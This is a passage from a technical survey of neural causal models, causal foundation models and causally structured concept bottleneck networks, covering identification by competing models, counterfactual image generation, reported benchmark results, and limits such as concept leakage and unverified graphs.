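The situation changes if the records include sodium intake, S, and the graph says that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium. The hidden factor must not affect sodium directly. Then the data determine the answer:

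- A quarter of people who eat a lot of vegetables have a high sodium intake.
- Averaging over the two diets, as in the adjustment formula for the drug example, gives a probability of high blood pressure of 0.375 under do(S = 0) and 0.75 under do(S = 1).
- The answer is therefore 0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.469.

Every NCM that fits the data and has this graph gives the same number.

Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting interventional probabilities, can derive the formula. Xia and colleagues search for disagreement instead. They train two NCMs with the same graph on the same records. One tries to make the queried probability Q as large as possible, and the other tries to make it as small as possible:

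loss for the largest Q = −(average log-probability of the records) − λ·log Q  
loss for the smallest Q = −(average log-probability of the records) − λ·log(1 − Q)

The weight λ falls from 1 to 0.001 during training, so that fitting the records matters most by the end. If the two models still give nearly the same value for Q, the researchers accept that value. With perfect training and unlimited data, they would accept a value exactly when the graph and the data determine it.

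Agreement among NCMs is good evidence only if their networks are flexible enough. If the networks for diet and blood pressure could not share a random number, every NCM that fitted the original diet data would give 0.375, and the procedure would accept this wrong answer.

Nor does agreement mean that the networks have found the true equations. In the version with sodium, the true equation is

S ← (NOT D) XOR U_S, where U_S is 1 with probability 1/4

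One NCM in the paper has a different equation, with U uniform between 0 and 1:

S ← 1 if D = 0 and U ≥ 1/4, or if D = 1 and U ≥ 3/4; otherwise 0

Under either equation, three quarters of people would have a high sodium intake on the low-vegetable diet and one quarter would on the high-vegetable diet, so the two models imply the same effects of diet on sodium in the population. But they imply opposite counterfactuals for someone who eats a lot of vegetables and has a high sodium intake. On the low-vegetable diet, this person's intake would have been low according to the true equation but still high according to the NCM.

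*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the search to counterfactuals, so it can detect disagreements like this one. Stronger assumptions rule out some of these disagreements. For example, *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) proves that counterfactuals are identifiable in a class of models that allows hidden common causes.

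### How well the search works

The experiments in the 2021 paper used eight small graphs with yes-or-no variables. In four of them, the graph and the data determine the effect of X on Y. For each graph, the researchers generated 20 random SCMs, drew 10,000 records from each, and trained the two NCMs for 3,000 passes through the data. They repeated every trial four times.

When the effect was undetermined, the gap between the two models grew quickly and stayed large. The procedure classified these cases well throughout training, and perfectly on two of the four graphs. When the effect was determined, the gap closed slowly, so accuracy improved gradually. In a preliminary round, a threshold of 0.03 separated most determined effects from most undetermined ones.

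That threshold is a weak point because the gap may stay large when training has not finished, or be small even though the effect is undetermined. The do-calculus can settle all eight cases from the graph alone, whereas these experiments took about 150 hours of processor time. But an NCM also estimates the effect and can generate new samples.

For the four graphs with a determined effect, the researchers tested the estimates on 1,000 to 1,000,000 records. A generative model without the graph learned to reproduce the records, but got the effect of X on Y wrong on every graph except the one where association and causation coincide. The NCM was competitive with a specialised statistical estimator, and did at least as well as the estimator when each of the other variables was a string of 20 binary digits. The graph was correct in all these tests because the researchers had used it to generate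 the data.

### Images and merged variables

An image has far too many possible values for the method above. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, had already built SCMs with an image as one of the variables, on the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. The hard step is abduction, which here means inferring the background factors behind a particular picture. For simple variables they used invertible networks, which can run backwards to recover the background value exactly. For the image, a second network estimates most of it. In their experiments, the counterfactual picture is then

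new image = old image + (predicted image with the new causes − predicted image with the old causes)

This keeps details of the original that the network cannot predict.

They tested it on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes make the digit brighter. Because they had written the true equations, they could compare each model's picture of a thicker digit with the correct one:

| Model | Average error per pixel |
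|---|---|
| the image depends on neither thickness nor brightness | 41.6 |
| the image depends on both, but thickness does not affect brightness | 31.8 |
| the true graph | 17.6 |

The model without the arrow from thickness to brightness fitted the observed data slightly better than the model with the true graph, at least on the lower bound that the researchers could compute (−5,527 against −5,693, where higher is better). But its counterfactual error was nearly twice as large, so choosing between the models by fit would have meant choosing the one with less accurate counterfactuals.

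Pawlowski and colleagues also modelled brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Raising a person's age in the model enlarged the fluid-filled ventricles slightly and shrank the brain, while the pattern of folds stayed the same. This is plausible, but nobody can observe the same brain at two ages at once, so the researchers suggest using a second scan some years later as an approximate check. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews later models of this type, which also answer counterfactual questions within a known causal graph.

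Nobody can draw a causal graph with an arrow for every pixel, either. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, therefore merge variables and values first and train an NCM on the result. In a study of restaurant meals and body weight, for example, they replace carbohydrates C, fat F and protein P with calories:

Z = 4C + 9F + 4P

These are the same operations as in causal abstraction, where a researcher who tests an algorithm against a network has both models. Here, the detailed model is unknown and the simple one has to be learned from data.

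Dropping the wrong variable can make a simplified model mispredict the effect of an intervention. In another of their examples, patients may take two doses of a cancer drug. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and the drug works only for them. The probability of recovery among patients who took both doses is 0.853, but if everyone took both it would be 0.5. A simpler model merges the doses into "treated or not", leaves out wealth and has no hidden common cause. It reproduces every observed probability but wrongly predicts that 0.853 of patients would recover if everyone took both doses. Allowing for a hidden common cause would avoid this error, but the merged data would then only place the answer between 0.29 and 0.95.

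### What such a model explains

In an NCM, a missing arrow guarantees that one variable has no direct effect on another. With the sodium graph, the network for blood pressure never receives the person's diet as an input, so training cannot make it use diet directly. Interchange intervention training gives no such guarantee, and units outside the alignment can still affect the output. A network may learn to ignore one of its inputs, so an arrow in the graph does not guarantee an effect. Pawlowski and colleagues also warn that a network may not separate the roles of its inputs as cleanly as intended.

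The graph doesn't describe what happens inside each small network. In the 2021 experiments, these networks had four hidden layers of 32 units, and none of those units has a meaning. If a variable is the XOR of its two parents, either the counting network or the difference network could compute it, and the NCM would behave the same on those inputs either way. This hardly matters for the link between diet and sodium, where people want to know how strong the effect is, but it matters more when one network generates a whole brain scan, because most of the computation is then inside a single equation.

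A graph can also correctly describe how the network computes but misrepresent the causal relationships in the world. An NCM built with the graph of Model 2 and trained on data from Model 1 will compute X from Y, as its graph specifies, even though X caused Y in the data. The graph explains a prediction only if the prediction comes from the NCM itself or from a classifier with a similar structure built in, such as a concept bottleneck with a causal graph. An NCM trained on a bank's records, for example, does not explain a different network that the bank already uses.

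### Networks trained on thousands of causal models

Causal foundation models answer causal questions without building an SCM for each dataset. Most are *prior-data fitted networks*, transformers that take a whole table of data as input. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random SCM and generate a table of records from it.
2. Use the same SCM to work out the answer to a causal question, such as the outcome for one person under a different treatment.
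3. Give the network the table and the question, and adjust its weights to bring its prediction closer to the answer.

Afterwards, a user can supply a new table and get an answer without further training. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) gives a general method for several standard types of causal problem. *Use What You Know* (2026) trains on SCMs with 2 to 52 variables and lets the user supply any known part of the causal graph.

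*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabPFN-CFM, a single network trained to answer questions at all three levels and to predict the graph. On simulated data with kinds of equation it had not seen in training, its squared error for interventions was 0.765, compared with 0.885 for the best earlier method. Supplying the true graph lowered the error to 0.739. Without the true graph, the network ranked true arrows above false ones 89 per cent of the time.

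Without the graph, TabPFN-CFM predicted interventions better than its predecessor Do-PFN on one real dataset, Amazon sales (0.455 against 0.593, where lower is better), and about equally well on another, law school admissions (0.904 against 0.900). The "correct" counterfactuals in both datasets come from already accepted causal models, so these tests don't show that the answers are true of the world.

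The hierarchy theorem still applies. If training had included only Model 1 and Model 2, equally often, the best possible network would output 0.625 for P(Y = 1) under do(X = 1), which is the average of 3/4 and 1/2 and is wrong for both models. The output depends on which SCMs the designers chose to simulate and how often.

Returning the range of possible answers would be more informative. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) trained a network to do this, using a distribution of SCMs that covers every possibility for variables with finitely many values. They tested it on pairs of yes-or-no variables, where the correct range is known. With 400 records, its ranges were as narrow as those of an established sampling method (0.63 on average), always covered the correct range, and took 25 milliseconds to compute instead of 1.5 seconds. For the original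 diet data, the correct range is 0.211 to 0.648.

These networks can answer causal questions correctly without containing a causal model as an NCM does. Zhu and colleagues train theirs to estimate answers directly instead of first estimating the SCM, and *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes earlier networks of this kind as approximating the effects of interventions "through black-box fitting". TabPFN-CFM predicts a graph as a separate output, but its training does not require it to use that graph when it predicts an outcome, so the graph and the predicted outcome could contradict each other.

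Researchers have begun to study what happens inside such networks, for example in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026). They could use an interchange intervention to test whether a network reasons with a graph. The test needs two tables whose data reveal which variable is the cause, so tables from Model 1 and Model 2 would not work because they look the same. The researchers would run the network on a table where X causes Y, replace the activations that seem to represent the direction of the arrow with those from a run on a table where Y causes X, and check whether the predicted effect of X on Y disappears.

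## Concept layers arranged as a causal graph

A doctor could draw a causal graph of features visible in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. A concept bottleneck includes variables like these in the network as a layer of named, human-readable concepts, and the prediction must pass through that layer. Recent versions add arrows between the concepts, so part of the network has the form of an SCM, as in a neural causal model, even when the input is an image.

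### The ordinary concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make a bottleneck by resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept. An encoder g computes the concepts from the input x, and a second, usually small network f computes the answer from the concepts alone:

c = g(x)  
y = f(c)

The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. The paper compares three ways to train the two parts:

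- *independent*: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts
- *sequential*: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions
- *joint*: both learn together, on a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and the answer

One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 clinical concepts. The other was to identify 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

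| Training | Error in the arthritis grade | Birds misidentified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it made the bird classifier less accurate. With the bottleneck, a radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite the bone-spur unit and get a new prediction.

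Koh and colleagues stress that editing a concept changes its value in the model, not in the patient. In their example, knee swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it, yet correcting the network's estimate of swelling can still improve the diagnosis.

### Changing the first concept in a chain

In an ordinary bottleneck, the encoder computes each concept from the input, and each concept feeds directly into the answer. The encoder can still predict that smokers often have bronchitis, because it computes both concepts from the same input. But no connection runs from one concept to the other, so changing the smoking concept doesn't change the bronchitis concept.

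Take an invented network that predicts a patient's risk of hospital admission. Smoking (S) causes bronchitis (B), which causes breathlessness (D). A flat bottleneck might compute the risk as

risk = 0.04·S + 0.2·B + 0.4·D

A network with the causal chain could instead use

B ← 0.2 + 0.6·S  
D ← 0.1 + 0.5·B  
risk ← 0.1 + 0.6·D

For one smoker, both networks have the same concept values and predict the same risk. Then someone changes S to 0:

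| | S | B | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either network, before the change | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| flat, do(S = 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| chain, do(S = 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| chain, do(S = 0) and do(B = 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Changing smoking in the flat network leaves bronchitis and breathlessness at a smoker's values. In the chain, the change passes through both. The last row holds bronchitis fixed, which blocks the chain's only path from smoking to the risk. In the flat network, smoking would still affect the risk, because S has its own connection to the output.

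### Causally reliable concept bottleneck models

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a design (C2BM) whose arrows are supposed to match causes in the world. The encoder computes a separate vector for each concept, which plays the part of the background factors in an SCM. A concept with no parents comes straight from its own vector. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its parents, which the network then converts into a probability:

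V_i = Σ θ_ij(x) · V_j

A small network computes the weights θ_ij from concept i's vector, so they vary with the input. A person can read the sum for any single input, and the varying weights let the model represent nonlinear relationships.

An expert can supply the concepts and the graph. Otherwise, the method builds the graph from data and background knowledge:

1. An algorithm searches for the graphs that best fit the labelled data. It leaves a connection without a direction where the data cannot settle one.
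2. For each of these connections, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) reads relevant passages from web pages or papers. It then chooses whether the first concept affects the second, the second affects the first, or neither. The method asks ten times and takes the most common answer.

The encoder and the weight networks then train together to predict every concept, including the answer. During training, the method randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values. To intervene on the trained model, a user replaces one concept's equation with a fixed value, and the model recomputes everything downstream.

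The researchers could check the graphs on five standard simulated systems and a set of coloured digits. These are the numbers of wrong connections for four of the simulated systems:

| System | True connections | Flat bottleneck | Data alone | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
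| Hailfinder (storms) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on Sachs, but the documents it could consult there apparently included the paper the system comes from. Without documents, there were 12 errors. Asking the language model about every pair of concepts, without searching the data, was much worse and produced 543 errors on Alarm.

Accuracy on the main task was about the same as for an opaque network. The comparison also included concept embedding models, which are flat but give each concept a vector instead of a single number. Some of the results, in per cent:

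| Dataset | Opaque network | Flat bottleneck (linear) | Concept embeddings | C2BM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.4 |
| Hailfinder | 72.0 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 74.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| birds, with added concepts | 60.3 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| chest X-rays | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 |

When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values, C2BM's accuracy on the remaining concepts rose faster than that of the other models, because each correction also improved the concepts downstream. They made the corrections in the order of the true graph, or of C2BM's own graph where the true one was unknown. This order favors a model built on that graph.

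The fairness test for C2BM used an invented hiring rule on photographs of celebrities. Applicants count as "qualified" if they are attractive or wear both heavy makeup and lipstick, and they should be hired if they are qualified and have a pointy nose. The test measured how much the concept "attractive" affected the hiring decision before and after fixing "qualified". Fixing it raised the effect from 12.3 to 21.9 percentage points in a linear flat bottleneck and reduced it to zero in C2BM.

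The design guarantees a result of zero, since the only path from "attractive" to the decision runs through "qualified". But the weights in the decision equation come from the photograph, so the decision could still depend on how attractive the face looks. The test would not detect this because it changed the concept but left the picture the same.

### Causal concept graph models

In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) aim to make a network's own reasoning legible, not to discover causes in the world. They call a network *causally opaque* if its users can't answer interventional and counterfactual questions about how it reaches its decisions. For example, a model might infer smoking from lung cancer and a heart attack from smoking. The first inference reverses the biological cause and effect, but a user could still follow the model's reasoning and predict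 what an intervention on it would do.

C2BM fixes its graph before training, whereas this method can learn the graph while it learns the task:

1. The network predicts each concept twice. The first prediction comes from the concept's own vector. The second also uses the first predictions of all the *other* concepts, so any concept could turn out to be a cause of any other.
2. A table of adjustable weights determines how strongly each concept affects each other one. The starting weights depend on how uncertain one concept remains when another is known. This can differ between the two directions.
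3. Training drops weights below a threshold and penalises cycles, in which a chain of arrows leads back to its start. If a few weak cycles survive, the method deletes their smallest weights.
4. The finished network computes the concepts in the order of the graph, starting with those that have no parents.

Accuracy over all concepts was within two percentage points of an opaque network's on four datasets. The researchers also perturbed the inputs on CelebA to cause errors. Correcting seven concepts then improved accuracy on the others by about 15 points. The flat models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain.

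They also tested blocking, as in the last row of the smoking example. Fixing the concept in the middle of a path reduced the effect of the first concept to zero on every dataset. In the flat models, 98 to 106 per cent of the effect remained. As with the hiring test, this confirms that the network follows its graph but doesn't test whether the graph is true.

### A concept layer on a frozen network

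The two designs above need training on concept labels from the start. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) add concepts to an already trained network. They freeze the network up to its last hidden layer and train an encoder that turns this layer's activations into one vector per concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode details of how it appears. A new output layer replaces the old one and computes the answer from these vectors.

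Let h(M) be the output for the concept vectors M, and h(0) the output when all the vectors are zero. Besides the usual losses for the task and the concepts, training penalises violations of three conditions:

- *Necessity:* if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that marks it as present should not change the output.
- *Sufficiency:* h(0) plus the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should give the correct output.
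- *Independence:* the separate contributions of all the concepts should add up to h(M) − h(0).

A concept's separate contribution is the change from h(0) when only its vector is switched on. An optional fourth condition prevents one concept from accounting for the effects of all the concepts present.

These conditions don't suit every task. In the invented hiring rule, "qualified" and "pointy nose" each contribute nothing alone but together change the decision, so a network that followed the rule exactly would violate both sufficiency and independence. The necessity condition also conflicts with expert correction, because a radiologist who switches on the bone spur concept after the network missed it wants the output to change.

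The main measure of success was the share of the concepts' total effect on the output that came from concepts actually present, in per cent:

| Task | With the causal losses | Same design without them | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| flying behind another aircraft | 94.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| driving in a racing game | 89.8 | 87.5 | 33.1 |
| identifying birds | not tried | 91.3 | 41.6 |

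Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which a zero vector contributes nothing, and a little comes from the causal losses. In the driving task, the model's actions had a squared error of 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier model, though both models could drive the track.

The bird result is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers measured a concept's effect by setting it to absent, but their design already gives absent concepts vectors close to zero, so removing one hardly changes anything. Absent concepts can also matter for good reason, since the lack of a crest helps rule out a cardinal.

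This method has no arrows between concepts, so changing "smoker" would not update "bronchitis". Its explanations also apply to the new output layer. If a company keeps using the original network, the method explains only a proxy for it, which is also the weakness of the causal proxy models described earlier.

### Whether the graph matches the world

When concepts are arranged in a causal graph, as in a neural causal model, an intervention on one concept can affect only the concepts downstream of it. The same intervention in the world may have different effects if the graph is wrong, and the model's predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether the graph is right.

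Dominici and colleagues give an example using pictures of simple shapes. In the data, an object's shape helps to determine its size. The learned graph had an arrow from size to shape instead, yet the model got 99.44 per cent of labels right, compared with 99.40 per cent for a model with the correct graph. Changing the size in the model with the learned graph would change the shape, although size does not affect shape in the data.

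Something similar happened with the faces. The learned graph has an arrow from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", while the graph from a separate causal discovery algorithm has the opposite arrow. The models using these graphs had accuracies of 78.2 and 78.4 per cent, respectively. Switching on "wearing lipstick" may switch on "attractive" in the second model, but can't in the first. Dominici and colleagues accept that repeated training can produce different graphs. In their view, a network has no single correct way to reach its decisions, and users can inspect several models and choose one that is fair. That is a reasonable answer for an auditor, but not for someone who wants to know the actual effect of wearing lipstick.

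*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* claims that the graph in its model, C2BM, approximates the world. Accuracy was about the same with the inferred graph as with the true one, which the researchers take as a sign that the inferred graph is good. But they also prove that C2BM can fit any relationship between inputs and answers regardless of its graph, so equal accuracy is weak evidence. Comparing the two graphs' connections directly gives better evidence, and this comparison found 22 errors on Hailfinder. The method doesn't allow for hidden common causes, which the researchers leave to future work.

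### Concept leakage

The proof that any graph can work relies on the weights changing between inputs. Suppose bronchitis is the only cause of breathlessness in the graph, and the network gives every patient a value of 0.5 for bronchitis. The weight can still be 1.6 for patients who look breathless on the scan and 0.2 for the rest, which gives breathlessness values of 0.8 and 0.1. The predictions are good, and the displayed equation shows bronchitis as the cause, but all the information came through the weight.

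This is a form of concept leakage, in which a concept layer passes information about the input to the answer that isn't part of what the concepts mean. It can also happen in a flat bottleneck. If two species both have black wings, the encoder might output 0.90 for one and 0.99 for the other. A reader would take both values to mean "black wings", but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

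Joint training encourages such leakage because it adjusts the concepts to reduce errors in the answer. In the bird experiment, joint training misidentified 19.9 per cent of birds, compared with 24.3 per cent for sequential training. Some of that improvement may come from leakage, though the experiment can't show how much. Measuring concept accuracy would not detect the leakage, since the joint model's concepts were if anything slightly more accurate. Independent training is the simplest remedy. The second network learns only from true concepts, so nothing in its training encourages it to treat 0.90 and 0.99 differently, but this method misidentified 24.0 per cent of birds in the experiment.

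Vectors can leak more information than single numbers. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, find that concept embeddings contain finer concepts that nobody labelled. The vector for "contains vegetables", for example, may also encode whether there are onions or carrots. Their method finds these concepts with sparse autoencoders and trains a new model in which they appear as named sub-concepts, so users can see and correct some of the hidden information. The hierarchy records category relations, such as onions being vegetables, rather than causal ones.

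The C2BM experiments show that a network can rely heavily on information its concepts don't capture. In one test, the researchers removed every concept from the Asia data except smoking and breathlessness, which the models had to predict. The flat bottlenecks fell to between 56 and 59 per cent accuracy, while C2BM reached 70.8 per cent, almost as high as the opaque network. The researchers consider this an advantage because real lists of concepts are seldom complete. But smoking alone could not have produced that accuracy, so an explanation that mentions only smoking leaves out much of what the network used.

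Training can push a network to rely on its concepts. Dominici and colleagues use true labels in place of the first predictions during training, partly to reduce leakage. They also reward the network when changing a concept has a large effect on the others. On the pictures of shapes, this raised the average effect from 6.9 to 17.5 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward makes the network less likely to ignore its concepts, but larger effects aren't necessarily more accurate.

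### The encoder and the labels

A concept layer does not explain how the encoder, an ordinary neural network, turns a picture into concepts. A radiologist can see that the model detected a bone spur, but not what in the X-ray led it to do so.

In the test with coloured digits, models had to tell odd digits from even ones. All the odd digits were green in the training data, but all the even ones were green in the test data. C2BM's graph correctly left out any arrow from colour to the answer, because the language model had rejected that connection. C2BM still failed the test, as did all the other models, because its encoder had learned to rely on colour. Once the researchers supplied the true digit, its accuracy rose to about 90 per cent, the largest improvement of any model.

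Human correction helps when someone knows a concept's correct value. Developers can also measure concept accuracy on new examples, but Koh and colleagues warn that an encoder may score well by using a shortcut that those examples also contain. Researchers could apply activation patching to the encoder, with a concept as the output, but they would again have to find the right internal variables.

Labelling every concept in every training example is expensive. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the cost:

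- For the chest X-rays, which had no concept labels, the C2BM pipeline had GPT-4o propose the concepts, and a model that matches images with text decided which were present. Accuracy was as high as the opaque network's, but without human labels nobody could check whether the concepts were right.
- Hill and colleagues need labels only for broad concepts, and discover the finer ones automatically. A person still has to look at examples to decide what each discovered concept means.
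- Rountree and colleagues labelled only 10 per cent of the aircraft data in one test. The share of the effect from concepts that were present fell from 97.3 to 93.3 per cent, within the variation between training runs.

Wrong labels did far more harm than missing ones. When 10 per cent of the aircraft labels were wrong, the share fell to 71.6 per cent, though concept accuracy barely changed. Automatic labelling saves money but may introduce errors of this kind.

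### Large language models

The experiments with these designs used image classifiers, small simulated datasets, and controllers for an aircraft and a racing car. They used language models only to propose concepts or choose the direction of arrows, and did not try to explain the language models themselves. The closest experiment to doing so is the causal proxy for restaurant reviews described earlier, but it used small models such as BERT and only predicted ratings.

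A model that writes text on any subject would need a far longer list of concepts than 112 bird attributes, and no single causal graph would suit every conversation. If the list were incomplete, the model would either write worse text or need another route for the missing information. With such a route, as in the Asia test, the named concepts would not account for everything that affects the output. A concept layer for one narrow decision, such as whether to refuse a request, seems more feasible because people could list and label the relevant concepts.
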